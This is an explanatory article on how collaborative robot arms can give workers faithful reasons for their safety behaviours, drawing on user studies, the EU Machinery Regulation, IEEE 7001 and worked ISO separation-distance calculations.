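# How robots can explain the reasons for their safety decisions to the people who work beside them

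## What a safety rationale is, and how it differs from announcing the next action

Factories have traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences, so showing that an installation was safe meant showing that the fence worked. That is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe, as Eder, Harper and Leonards pointed out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014). Robots that share a workspace with people have no fence, so they track where people are and slow down, stop, limit how hard they press, or decline an instruction. People nearby can see what the robot does but not why. A safety rationale is the safety reason for a robot's behavior, whether stated in general or specific terms.

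A worker walks towards a robot arm at a workbench, and by the time she is 0.9 m away the arm has slowed. At full speed, this arm needs 1.19 m of clearance, based on how fast she and the arm might move and how long the arm takes to stop. She is now too close for full speed but not for a lower one, because a slower arm stops in less space. The arm is working properly, but from where she stands it could equally be finishing its job, waiting for a part or breaking down.

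### The safety behaviours a worker meets

Slowing a robot as a person gets closer is called speed and separation monitoring. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) lists it and limits on contact force among the most widely adopted safety mechanisms. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes two common versions. In one, the robot slows gradually as the person approaches, and in the other, it drops to a fixed speed once the person enters a marked-out area. The arm in the example could use either.

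A protective stop is a halt that the safety system commands, for instance because someone has entered the space the arm is moving through. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. After a protective stop, the arm may stay in what the current standard calls monitored standstill, in which it holds still with its power on while the safety system checks that it does not move.

Limits on contact force apply where touching is possible or intended. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, added detailed limits in its 2025 edition. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares that edition with its predecessor. The new edition gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, with one set for a body part that the robot has clamped and another for a body part that can recoil. It also replaces the term "collaborative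 robot" with "collaborative application", on the grounds that safety depends on the whole installation and not just the arm. This matters for explanation because identical arms in different cells may need different clearances.

A robot's refusal of an instruction can come from the same mechanism as its other safety decisions, even though it looks like a different sort of behaviour. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the robot's task plan proposes an action and a safety controller checks it against fixed limits before anything moves. If the action would break a limit, the controller overrides the plan and picks a safer action. If the worker has just asked for the blocked action, she experiences the override as a refusal. A limit that is restricting the robot at a given moment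 is called an active constraint.

### Four levels of account

The arm that has slowed at 0.9 m could account for itself in four ways.

| Level | Message | What the worker can predict from it |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action message | "I am slowing down." | The arm's motion over the next second or so |
| Trigger | "You are 0.9 m away." | That her distance matters, so stepping back will probably help |
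| Rule | "At full speed I need 1.19 m of clearance." | Where full speed becomes possible again |
| Purpose | "I slow down so that I can stop before I touch you if you step towards me." | Roughly how the arm will behave in situations she has not yet seen |

A message that announces only the robot's next action gives no reason for it. The message helps a worker time a reach and is enough for many purposes, but the worker still has to work out what the action is for. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) tested this kind of inference. Participants read a robot's plan as a growing list of actions and, after each new action, guessed which of three goals the robot was pursuing or answered that they did not know. A slowing arm is harder to interpret than a list of actions because, as Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*,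 hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure.

Naming the trigger removes most of that ambiguity for the present moment. The worker knows that the arm has responded to her, but not whether 1 m would have been far enough or whether a trolley in the same spot would have had the same effect. Stating the rule gives her the exact distance, but only for this arm, in this cell, at this speed.

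The rule also doesn't help when the arm slows for some other reason. Suppose a forklift parks in front of the arm's sensors and the arm slows with nobody within three metres. A worker who has learned only the 1.19 m rule will reasonably conclude that the arm is faulty, but one who has learned the rule's purpose has a fair chance of working out that the arm can't count on stopping in time for someone it can't detect. Xu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a construction robot slows because a forklift blocks its view and its confidence in what it can see falls to 0.52, below the required 0.6. A worker who knows the purpose can also expect that the arm should need more room when it picks up a load that makes it slower to stop, without having heard a rule about loads.

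A worker can tell from the purpose which way the arm's behaviour will change, but not by how much. The purpose can also mislead, since a worker might take "so that I can stop before I touch you" as a promise that the arm will stop even for a hand its sensors cannot detect. An explanation that gives the purpose therefore still needs the rule and the trigger.

Some experimental evidence from outside robotics suggests that purposes carry over to new cases. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, described invented plants, animals and artifacts to online participants (252 in the first of two experiments). One item was a garment whose cloth was thick because it was woven on a special double loom, and the thickness protected the wearer from rough underbrush. Participants read both facts, explained the thickness in their own words, and judged whether further properties of the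 cloth, such as a tight weave, would hold for other garments. Those who had explained the thickness by its function were more likely to extend the properties to garments with the same function. The link was weaker between explaining it by parts and processes and extending the properties to garments that shared those. Because all participants had the same information, the difference seems to lie in which explanation they had in mind.

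This is encouraging for the purpose level, but the comparison is loose because a trigger or a rule is not quite the same as a mechanism like the double loom. The experiment also measured which way people generalised, not whether they were right, so a worker who hears the purpose may still make wrong predictions about a real arm.

People do not always ask for reasons. In *User-centered Feedback Design in Person-following Robots for Older Adults* (2021), every participant wanted the robot to announce what it was currently doing, 38% also wanted the reason, and 23% wanted to hear about its future actions. The researchers kept the current-action level for their next stage. That was sensible for a robot that only started, followed and stopped, because the reasons for those actions are mostly obvious. The findings are weaker evidence about what workers want from a robot arm that slows for causes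 they cannot see.

### Two meanings of "abstract"

A purpose is more abstract than a trigger, in the sense that it covers more situations. "Abstract" also has another meaning in the literature on explanation. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, define abstract explanations as vague ones that conceal details of the situation. Their simulated self-driving car gave passengers messages such as "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane", where the specific version named a red traffic light. Both messages explain one particular stop, but the first leaves out information. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about vague explanations, not about whether to give people general reasons.

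The two properties vary independently. "I always keep enough distance to stop before I touch anyone who steps towards me" is general but precise, because it identifies the harm, the person at risk and the movement that would cause the harm. "Something near me has changed, so I am slowing down" is vague, even though it concerns only this moment. "I slow down for safety reasons" is both general and vague, and is probably what people fear when they hear that a robot will give abstract explanations. From here on, "abstract" means general, and "vague" means leaving out detail about the present situation.

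Several designs already make related distinctions. Veloso (2017), in slides on mobile robots that describe their own journeys, lists abstraction and specificity as separate dimensions of an explanation. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) separates how precise a message is from whether it justifies the action, and builds all four combinations, including one that is short and possibly ambiguous about what the robot is doing but precise about why. The narration system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) has a mode for ordinary users that leaves out numerical values and part names, and a debugging mode that keeps them. Leaving out the numbers makes a message easier to take in but not more general, because a sentence about an arm's current slowdown still describes only that slowdown.

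### What robots signal today

Most current robots announce only their next action, or communicate even less. Xu and colleagues say robots usually use indicator lights, warning sounds and short status texts. These signals show that some constraint has taken effect, but they seldom show what triggered it, why the robot did not do something else, or what would have to change before work could resume.

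*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory deployment in which a light on the robot's table is green in normal operation, yellow when the robot has slowed and red when it has stopped. The slow-down zone extends 0.3–0.6 m beyond the edge of the table. A neural network estimates how much of this zone and of the working area an obstacle fills. The robot drops to 70% of its normal speed if the obstacle fills more than 0.1% of the slow-down zone, and stops if it fills more than 0.1% of the working area. Workers repeatedly triggered the system when they came to load and unload materials. The monitor is a research prototype without safety certification. The yellow light shows a worker that the robot has slowed, but not where the zone ends or whether the robot slowed because of her or the crate she has just put down.

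Standards now define more of these signals, but the signals still represent states rather than explain the rules behind them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annex on symbols in the first part of ISO 10218 grew from two symbols to seven in the 2025 edition, with additions for states such as power off, emergency stop and external control. The second part of the standard requires the instruction handbook to give stopping distances for installations that use speed and separation monitoring. Some of the material for a rule-level explanation is therefore already written down, but in a technical document that a worker wondering why the arm has slowed is unlikely to have at hand.

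Bystanders, who only pass by a robot, have no handbook. *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of a cleaning robot at an airport gate that halts in a stream of passengers. The passengers cannot tell whether it is yielding to them or about to go. They start to walk around it, and at almost the same moment it sets off again, so a mother and child have to hurry to get past. A lamp that meant "stopped" would not have helped them, because they could already see that.

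### The questions a reason has to answer

Veloso's slides also list things people might ask a service robot, from "What are you going to do next?" to "Why are you late?" A next-action message answers the first. The second is a contrastive question, which asks why one thing happened instead of another, in this case why the robot arrived late instead of on time. The alternative the person expected is called the foil. For the arm, the natural contrastive question is "Why didn't you carry on?", and the foil is carrying on at full speed. A counterfactual question asks what would happen if something were different, such as "What if I step back?"

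A good answer to either question has to be faithful, which means it must name what actually determined the behaviour, not just a plausible reason. Xu and colleagues aim for this by having the robot answer from a decision trace, a stored record of the situation, the chosen behaviour and the constraints active at the time. They demonstrate the design on a simulated construction scene and have not yet tried it with users.

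### What a wrong picture costs

The worker will form some explanation of why the arm is slowing, whether or not anyone gives her one. Eder and colleagues, drawing on psychological work, note that people interpret any movement they observe in another agent as having a purpose. The result is a mental model, the working picture of the robot's behavior that she uses to predict what it will do. Her trust is calibrated if she relies on the robot about as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Her perceived safety is how safe she feels beside it, which can differ from how safe she is. In a study by Omeiza and colleagues, passengers felt less safe when the car's explanations revealed many perception errors, although those errors never affected how it drove.

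Workers waste time when they think a robot is more easily triggered or less capable than it is. If a worker thinks the arm slows at random, she has no reason to stand 30 cm further back, and the arm will keep slowing each time she waits beside it. She may also look for ways around the safety system. The 2025 standard added guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at manual loading stations, evidently in anticipation of some of this behavior. Pagliarani and colleagues add that low expectations tend to sustain themselves, because people who avoid a capable robot never find out what it can do.

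Overestimating a robot is worse than underestimating it. A worker who has watched the arm slow for her a hundred times may decide that it always detects her, and start leaning across its path. If she does this from a side that its sensors do not cover, the arm may not slow. Pagliarani and colleagues likewise write that underestimating a robot leaves useful capabilities unused, while overestimating it can end in physical contact that the person did not anticipate. Visible faults cannot be counted on to correct an overestimate. They cite an experiment in which people went along with irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy.

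## Deciding which safety decisions need a reason, and for whom

The people who install a robot arm can decide in advance which of its safety behaviours should come with a reason. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List the safety behaviours, with a separate line for each cause. Slowing because a person is near and slowing because a forklift blocks the sensors look the same from the workbench, but they call for different responses.
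2. Mark each behaviour that surprises people or interrupts their work.
3. Record who is present when it happens: the operator, who runs the robot; the co-worker, who shares its task or space; or a bystander.
4. Write down the question each of these people would probably ask, and the least detailed account that answers it.

A log of slowdowns and stops will show which behaviours interrupt work, but finding out which ones surprise people means watching or asking them. Looking only for surprise would miss some behaviours, because the worker most likely to rely on the arm too much is the one it no longer surprises. The behaviours that people come to rely on are therefore worth marking as well, even if nobody asks about them.

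### Why not explain everything

Explanations can be stressful and add to mental load, according to earlier findings cited in *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), a study of what 66 people wanted explained in software they had recently used. The study concludes that software should give only the explanations people want.

Similarly, in the manufacturing study *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), participants in the roles of worker and developer rated generated explanations of machine-learning models. They found the detail occasionally unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive, and preferred a short summary first, with further detail optional.

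The problem is worse with a robot arm because it may slow for the same worker dozens of times in a shift. If it gives her the full reason every time, she will probably stop listening and so miss the one message about a blocked sensor.

### What people want to ask

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected questions that people would ask a household robot. Each of 100 people recruited online watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two written scenarios, from a pool of 15 videos and 7 texts. After each one, they wrote four questions that the robot should be able to answer about its task and behaviour. The researchers discarded commands phrased as questions and other unusable entries, then sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

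The most common questions in the dataset, at 21.4%, were about the details of what the robot had done. Why-questions made up 9.8%, and 28% of these named an alternative to what the robot did, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" Questions about potential issues made up another 6.1%. Most of those were what-if questions, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. There is no overall figure for how often people ask about safety, because those questions are scattered across categories, for instance among those asking whether the robot had checked something before it started.

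Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was to them that a robot could answer each of their questions. Questions about potential issues had the highest average rating, at 4.01. Why-questions had the second lowest, at 3.58, although no category averaged below 3.5.

This is weak grounds for designing a workplace robot that answers what-if questions but doesn't give reasons for its past behaviour, because the videos were taken from robot demonstrations in which people mostly watch or receive an object.

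The researchers list robot errors and breaches of social norms among the scenes they would still like to film. A worker whom the arm has just interrupted has more cause to ask why. The interest in what-if questions probably carries over better, since "What if I step back?" is a question of the same kind. That interest is also a reason to state the purpose, since a worker who knows it can answer some of these questions herself.

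### Surprise and the wish for a reason

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied moments when a robot does something unexpected. A belief-desire-intention robot's software keeps explicit records of what the robot takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and which plans it has committed to. In the paper's opening example, a user asks the robot to load used cups into the dishwasher, but it leaves them on the table and goes to open the dishwasher first.

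The survey had 33 volunteers from academic institutions, 70% of them aged 25 to 34. They saw a still picture of a kitchen with a robot and read up to six scenarios, each describing a household task and an action likely to be unexpected. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

People who were more surprised were more likely to want an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If the ratings entered the model as numbers from 1 to 5, the model's estimated chance of wanting an explanation was about 42% for people who were not at all surprised and 89% for those who chose the midpoint.

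That interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat the 120 responses as independent even though they came from only 33 people. The survey also doesn't measure how often people want reasons for routine behaviour, since every scenario involved an unexpected action.

The six kinds of explanation fell into two clearly separated groups:

| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness (1–5) |
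|---|---|
| Key factors in the situation behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key factors plus a redundant next action | 4.06 |
| An extensive account of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive account of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal alone | 1.59 |
| The single action alone | 1.53 |

The lowest-rated explanation, the single action, resembles a next-action message. The highest-rated one resembles a trigger combined with the relevant part of the rule. In the dishwasher example, the robot might say that it cannot open the door while it is holding cups.

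The low score for the high-level goal may not apply to explanations of why a robot takes a safety precaution. Users usually set the goal of a household chore themselves, so hearing it again adds nothing, but a worker may never have heard why the arm keeps its distance. The score is still a good reason not to offer a purpose on its own. None of the six types is defined as a goal added to the key factors, so the survey doesn't show whether a purpose improves an explanation that already names the trigger.

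Wang and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect surprising actions. For each action, the software stores the set of actions the user expects next. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set, so it does not explain the same sequence again. Designers can fill in obvious sequences beforehand, such as opening a door and then going through it, and can keep a separate set for each user.

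To suit a safety system, this approach would have to distinguish between causes as well as actions. Suppose the arm places a part, slows because the worker is close, and explains why. The next day it places a part and slows because a forklift blocks its sensors. The sequence of actions is the same, so the worker gets no explanation, even though the cause is new to her. Storing the active constraint along with the action would solve this.

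Evidence from industrial tasks is thinner. Pro²Future's *Adaptive Explainability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025) summarises a qualitative study in which people did a simplified industrial task with a cobot, a robot built to work alongside people. To provoke uncertainty, the researchers had the cobot sometimes pause, deliver the wrong part or move ambiguously. They asked participants to think aloud, interviewed them, and measured their pupils and heart rates.

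Participants consistently wanted status updates and guidance that fitted the situation, in simple forms such as short text and light signals. The summary does not give the number of participants, so the finding is better evidence of what some users want than of how common that wish is. The request for guidance is still useful for the fourth step of the procedure, because a worker who wants to know what to do next needs to know the rule as well as the trigger.

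### How needs differ by role

The same robot can seem safer to people in one role than to people in another. In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) staged a medical evacuation with a mobile robot on an 11 m route. Thirty-one participants played casualties and rode on the robot, while 30 stood along the route as bystanders. Each participant took part in six runs, at speeds between 0.3 and 0.75 m/s, and rated their overall safety after each run from 1 (unsafe) to 7 (overly safe). The average rating was 5.46 among bystanders and 4.23 among casualties. Casualties also trusted the robot less, with an average of 3.20 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for bystanders.

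The casualties' direct safety ratings rose from 3.58 out of 5 on the first run in each mode to 4.11 on the second. The paper nevertheless reports that they felt less safe with repeated exposure, based on an index that the researchers fitted to distance, speed and safety ratings. The direct ratings seem the better guide to how people felt.

The experiment shows that perceived safety differs by role, but it did not test explanations, so it does not show that people in different roles need different reasons. It suggests that designers should not rely on onlookers to judge how safe a robot feels to the person working within its reach.

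The questions people ask also vary with their experience of robots. In the household dataset, Wachowiak and colleagues found that people with little robot experience devoted 23.3% of their questions to the details of what the robot had done, compared with 15.7% for more experienced people, who asked more about potential issues. A new worker may therefore need to hear the purpose of a rule before she knows enough to ask about it.

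People also differ in the vocabulary they understand. In the manufacturing evaluation, *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, developers gave higher and more consistent ratings than workers. Undefined technical terms in the explanations sometimes confused the workers. A co-worker at a robot arm may only need to know where to stand, while the arm's operator may want the name of the active constraint and its exact limit.

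### What the law and standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Point 1.7.1.1 of its essential health and safety requirements (Annex III, consolidated text of 29 May 2026) requires the information needed to control a machine to be unambiguous and easily understood. The information also "shall not be excessive to the extent of overloading the operator", which gives manufacturers a legal reason to be selective.

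Item (g) of point 1.1.6, on ergonomics, does mention reasons. Manufacturers must take into account, where relevant, the principle that certain machines should make their plans clear to operators, including "what it is going to do and why".

This duty covers only machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Annex I links self-evolving behaviour to machine learning, so a robot arm that slows according to a fixed formula would probably fall outside the duty. The duty also concerns planned actions, whereas workers often want to know why the arm has just done something.

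The item names only operators, whom the regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. The regulation has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. A co-worker who loads parts into the arm might count as an operator, but someone who works at the next bench probably would not.

Point 1.3.7 also covers people who are not operators. It requires manufacturers to adapt the prevention of contact risks and psychological stress both to people who interact with a machine and to those who only share a space with it. Point 1.2.1 requires self-evolving machinery to allow data to be recorded on safety-related decisions made by its software-based safety systems. The data must be kept for a year, but only to demonstrate conformity to the authorities on request. The law can therefore require a record of how a machine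 reached a safety decision without entitling the worker beside it to an explanation.

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is more explicit about reasons. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes the draft, and IEEE (2022) published the final version in March 2022. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard sets five levels of transparency for each group of people with an interest in the system. The table summarizes the draft's requirements for robots.

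| Level | Users | Bystanders and the general public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | The robot is recognisable as a machine |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation of that information | Warnings and information about the data it collects |
| 3 | **Reason first required:** a function that answers "why did you just do that?" | – |
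| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | – |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | – |

Winfield and colleagues describe only the first two levels for bystanders, and neither requires a reason for the robot's behaviour. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a robot could answer what-if questions without answering why-questions. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot can comply without ever giving a reason. The level is meant to be chosen based on an assessment of the ethical risks.

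Their worked example is a fictional cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. They argue that it doesn't need levels 3 and 4 for users because it has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. The passengers who misread a halted cleaning robot at an airport gate are a reason to doubt that argument. The number of different causes each behaviour can have matters more than the number of behaviours. A robot arm, for example, can slow down for several reasons.

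### The procedure applied to the arm

The table below applies the four steps to the arm at the workbench. The questions are guesses, and the installer should check them with the people who work there. The last column gives the minimum information needed to answer each question, but not when or through what channel to deliver it.

| Behaviour | Who sees it | Likely question | Level of reason needed |
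|---|---|---|---|
| The arm slows as someone comes within 1.19 m | New co-worker | "Why didn't you carry on?" | Trigger and rule, plus the purpose on early occasions |
| The arm slows for the same person for the hundredth time | Experienced co-worker | None | Next-action message, with an occasional reminder of the purpose and of what the sensors cannot detect |
| The arm slows with nobody nearby because a forklift blocks its sensors | Co-worker and operator | "Is it broken?" | Trigger and purpose for both, plus the rule for the operator |
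| The arm makes a protective stop when someone reaches into its path | Co-worker | "What has to happen before it starts again?" | Trigger and rule |
| The arm stops because someone has pressed the emergency stop | Other people nearby | "What happened?" | Trigger |
| The arm refuses an instruction to speed up while someone is 0.9 m away | The person who gave the instruction | "Why won't you do what I asked?" | Trigger, rule and purpose |
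| The arm stops after touching someone lightly | Co-worker | "What if it hits me harder next time?" | Trigger, rule and purpose |
| The arm slows as a visitor walks past | Bystander | "Is it safe to keep walking?" | Next-action message |

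## Recovering the true reason from the robot's safety controller

The surest way for a robot to explain truthfully why it slowed its arm is to take the reason from the calculation that slowed it. If the robot instead composes a plausible explanation afterwards, it may tell a worker she was too close when a forklift was blocking its sensors. She will then step back, but the arm will stay slow because the forklift is still blocking them.

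### Early systems that explained from their own rules

Researchers built robots that explain their actions from their own decision rules well before anyone applied the idea to industrial safety. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes one that travels through a building with a human companion. Its navigation software consists of small procedures called Advisors, each with its own reason for preferring or rejecting a move. A few are strict rules that can order or veto a move, and one of these vetoes any move that ends too close to an obstacle. If the vetoes rule out everything except standing still, the robot says, "I decided to wait because there's not enough room to move forward." This safety explanation is faithful because the vetoes alone determined the decision.

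When the strict rules leave more than one move open, the other Advisors score each move from 0 to 10 and the robot takes the move with the highest total. WHY then measures how strongly each Advisor favoured that move over the alternatives, and leaves out Advisors with only a weak preference. In the paper's worked example, one Advisor gives the winning move a full 10, but the explanation omits that Advisor because it also gave two other moves 8 and 9. This seems right, since a reason that supports nearly every option does little to explain the choice among them.

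*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a robot that uses formal logic to reason about arranging objects on a table. To explain why it did not do something, the robot looks up the rules that forbid the action and checks which of their conditions held at the time. When asked why it did not put a blue cube on a tennis ball, it answers that the ball has an irregular surface. It can also explain a belief by working backwards, rule by rule, to the observations that support it. A robot arm could use the same method to trace "my view is poor" back to "there is a forklift in front of my sensor".

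These robots had an advantage over a robot arm because their rules already read much like sentences. An industrial safety controller mostly compares distances and speeds many times a second, so its designers have to decide what it should record.

### A record the robot can answer from

The decision trace that Xu and colleagues propose is such a record. At each moment the robot assembles what they call a safety state, which has four parts:

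- the human: the worker's position, direction of movement and role
- the robot: its pose, speed and load
- the environment: blocked views and moving equipment nearby
- the safety parameters: limits such as the minimum distance and the minimum visibility

The controller tests this state against a set of rules, each pairing a condition with a behaviour. For example, if the worker is closer than the minimum distance, the robot stops. The controller adds every rule whose condition holds to the list of active constraints. If several rules apply, it uses a fixed order of priority to choose which safer behaviour replaces the planned one. The robot then stores the safety state, the behaviour and the list as the trace.

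In their construction case, the robot slows down because a forklift has cut its visibility confidence to 0.52, against a minimum of 0.6. It handles the three kinds of question differently:

- "Why did you slow down?" The robot reads the active constraint from the trace and reports that its visibility confidence is below the minimum.
- "Why didn't you carry on?" The robot takes the foil, carrying on, and checks which safety parameter it would violate. Here it is again the visibility minimum, since carrying on requires 0.6.
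- "What if the forklift moves?" The robot copies the safety state, changes the copy as the question suggests, and runs the same tests on it. If no constraint remains active, it can say that it would resume.

A what-if question cannot loosen a safety limit, because it changes only the copied description of the human, the robot or the environment. The safety parameters stay the same, and an alternative counts as feasible only if it satisfies every constraint, so a worker cannot get the robot to accept 0.52 by asking. The answer also shouldn't affect the robot's motion until the robot's sensors confirm that the forklift has gone.

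Some what-if questions need more than the controller's rules. If a worker proposes to step back, the robot can use her question to work out her new distance. But to say how far its confidence would rise once the forklift moved, it would need a model of its own sensors and of what stands behind the forklift. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) make a similar distinction in their review, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*. They say a robot can explain its present actions from its current plan and knowledge, but to explain why it did one thing instead of another, it has to represent how things might have gone. Without such a model, the robot can honestly give only a conditional answer about the forklift, such as "If my visibility confidence reaches 0.6, I can carry on."

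The framework is still at an early stage. The prototype is simulated, hasn't been tested with users, and has only a handful of hand-written rules. Xu and colleagues expect the explanations to add little computing time but give no measurements. The rules don't yet allow for uncertainty in the sensor readings, so confidences of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to different behaviour even if the difference is noise.

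Anyone who built the system would also face two smaller gaps. The paper uses one symbol both for the action that the task plan proposes and for the behaviour that the controller selects, and the trace can store only one of them. A robot that stores only the selected behaviour cannot tell a worker whether the safety controller changed the planned action, or how. The paper's rules also make the robot pause when visibility is too low, but in the 0.52 case it slows down instead, and the trace would not show why.

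### An offer that conflicts with a rule

The construction case also contains a conversation in which the robot has paused because of the forklift, and the worker asks what would happen if he guided it past by hand. The robot offers to follow him if he stays within one metre of its right side. He agrees, and it switches to a manual-follow mode.

Elsewhere, the paper gives a 1.5 m zone in which the robot stops for a worker as an example of a distance limit. A worker who accepted the offer would be standing inside that zone. One of the prototype's rules stops the robot when a worker is too close, and another selects manual following when a worker is in the guidance zone, so both would be active at once. The outcome would depend on the rules' priority order, which the paper mentions but does not specify.

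If stopping has priority, the robot's offer was false, because it will stop as soon as the worker takes his place. If following has priority, the 1.5 m rule has an exception, and a worker who has heard only the rule does not fully know when the robot will move near him. The offer also seems to conflict with the requirement that an alternative satisfy every constraint. The paper states that guidance at close range mitigates the visibility problem, but does not explain how.

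The conflict may come only from how the material is presented. The 1.5 m figure illustrates how the rules work in general, and the construction scene gives no number for the minimum distance. A designer could also resolve the conflict by giving manual following its own limits. This has a precedent in industry. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 already listed hand guiding separately from speed and separation monitoring as a method of collaboration.

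With separate sets of limits, though, switching modes is itself a safety decision. The trace would need to record the mode, the rule that permitted the switch and the priority order in force. The what-if calculation would also have to cover the steps between the current state and the end state. The worker has to walk up to the robot before it can follow him, so if the ordinary limits forbid that approach, the robot can't start following him even if following is allowed.

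### The arm's clearance, term by term

The main rule for the arm at the workbench is that its distance from the worker must be at least the protective separation distance, the technical name for the clearance it needs. The equation for this distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. Marvel and Norcross analyse it in detail for NIST, the US standards institute, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the equation into Annex L, which is binding.

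*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms. They are the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes, the distance the robot covers while it reacts, its braking distance, an allowance for how far a hand may intrude before the sensors detect it, and margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the arm brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, and the required distance *D* is

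*D* = *w* × (*r* + *b*) + *v* × *r* + *v* × *b* / 2 + *A*

where *w* is the person's speed, *v* the arm's speed, *r* the reaction time, *b* the braking time and *A* the allowances added together.

The example uses 1.6 m/s for *w*. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), another standard, ISO 13855, sets this speed for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. The other values are illustrative: a reaction time of 0.1 s, allowances totaling 0.30 m, and a braking time of 0.3 s from full speed or 0.1 s from a reduced speed.

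| Part of the clearance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| Arm's travel while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| Arm's travel while it brakes | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m | 0.25 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.0125 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Required distance | 1.19 m | about 0.66 m |

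With the worker at 0.9 m, the arm therefore has to slow down but need not stop.

An arm that adjusts its speed continuously can turn the rule around and calculate the highest speed that the present distance allows, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the formula. In the letters used here, with *a* for the rate at which the arm brakes and *d* for the actual distance, it is

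*v* = √(*w*² + (*a* × *r*)² + 2 × *a* × (*d* − *A*)) − *a* × *r* − *w*

At 0.9 m, this allows the arm to move at about 0.65 m/s if it brakes as hard as it does from full speed, or about 0.52 m/s if it brakes more gently, as the reduced-speed figures imply.

Some cells never evaluate the equation while they run. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a design with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. Engineers calculate the boundaries in advance, taking reaction and braking into account, and the robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one. With boundaries at 1.19 m and 0.66 m, the arm would be moving at about 0.45 m/s when the worker is 0.9 m away. A faithful explanation of that speed would give the two boundaries as the arm's rule, because the controller applies them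 directly.

More than half of the 1.19 m is room for the worker's own movement. The calculation uses an assumed speed for her and treats her as walking straight towards the arm, even when she is standing still. The arm could therefore truthfully say "I am slowing down in case you step towards me", but not "because you are walking towards me". Parma and colleagues propose a controller that uses the person's measured movement and acceleration. With that controller, her approach could be the reason the arm slows down.

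The assumed speed also varies between installations. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 m/s, half the walking figure, because its workspace was small. If the arm in the example allowed for a reaching hand at 2.0 m/s, it would need 1.35 m of clearance at full speed. The clearance a robot states depends on which speed was chosen, so the trace should include the assumed speed among the safety parameters.

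### Three answers from the same numbers

If a worker asks, "Why did you slow down?", the arm can answer, "You are 0.9 m away, and at full speed I need 1.19 m." But she may ask ten seconds after the arm slowed, when she has moved and the arm is slow for a different reason. The arm then has to look up the log entry from when the slowdown began. If she asks, "Why are you still slow?", it should use the latest entry. Parma and colleagues run their controller 500 times a second, so logging every cycle would produce 14.4 million entries in an eight-hour shift. It would be more practical to store an entry only when the list of active constraints changes, along with the measurements at that moment.

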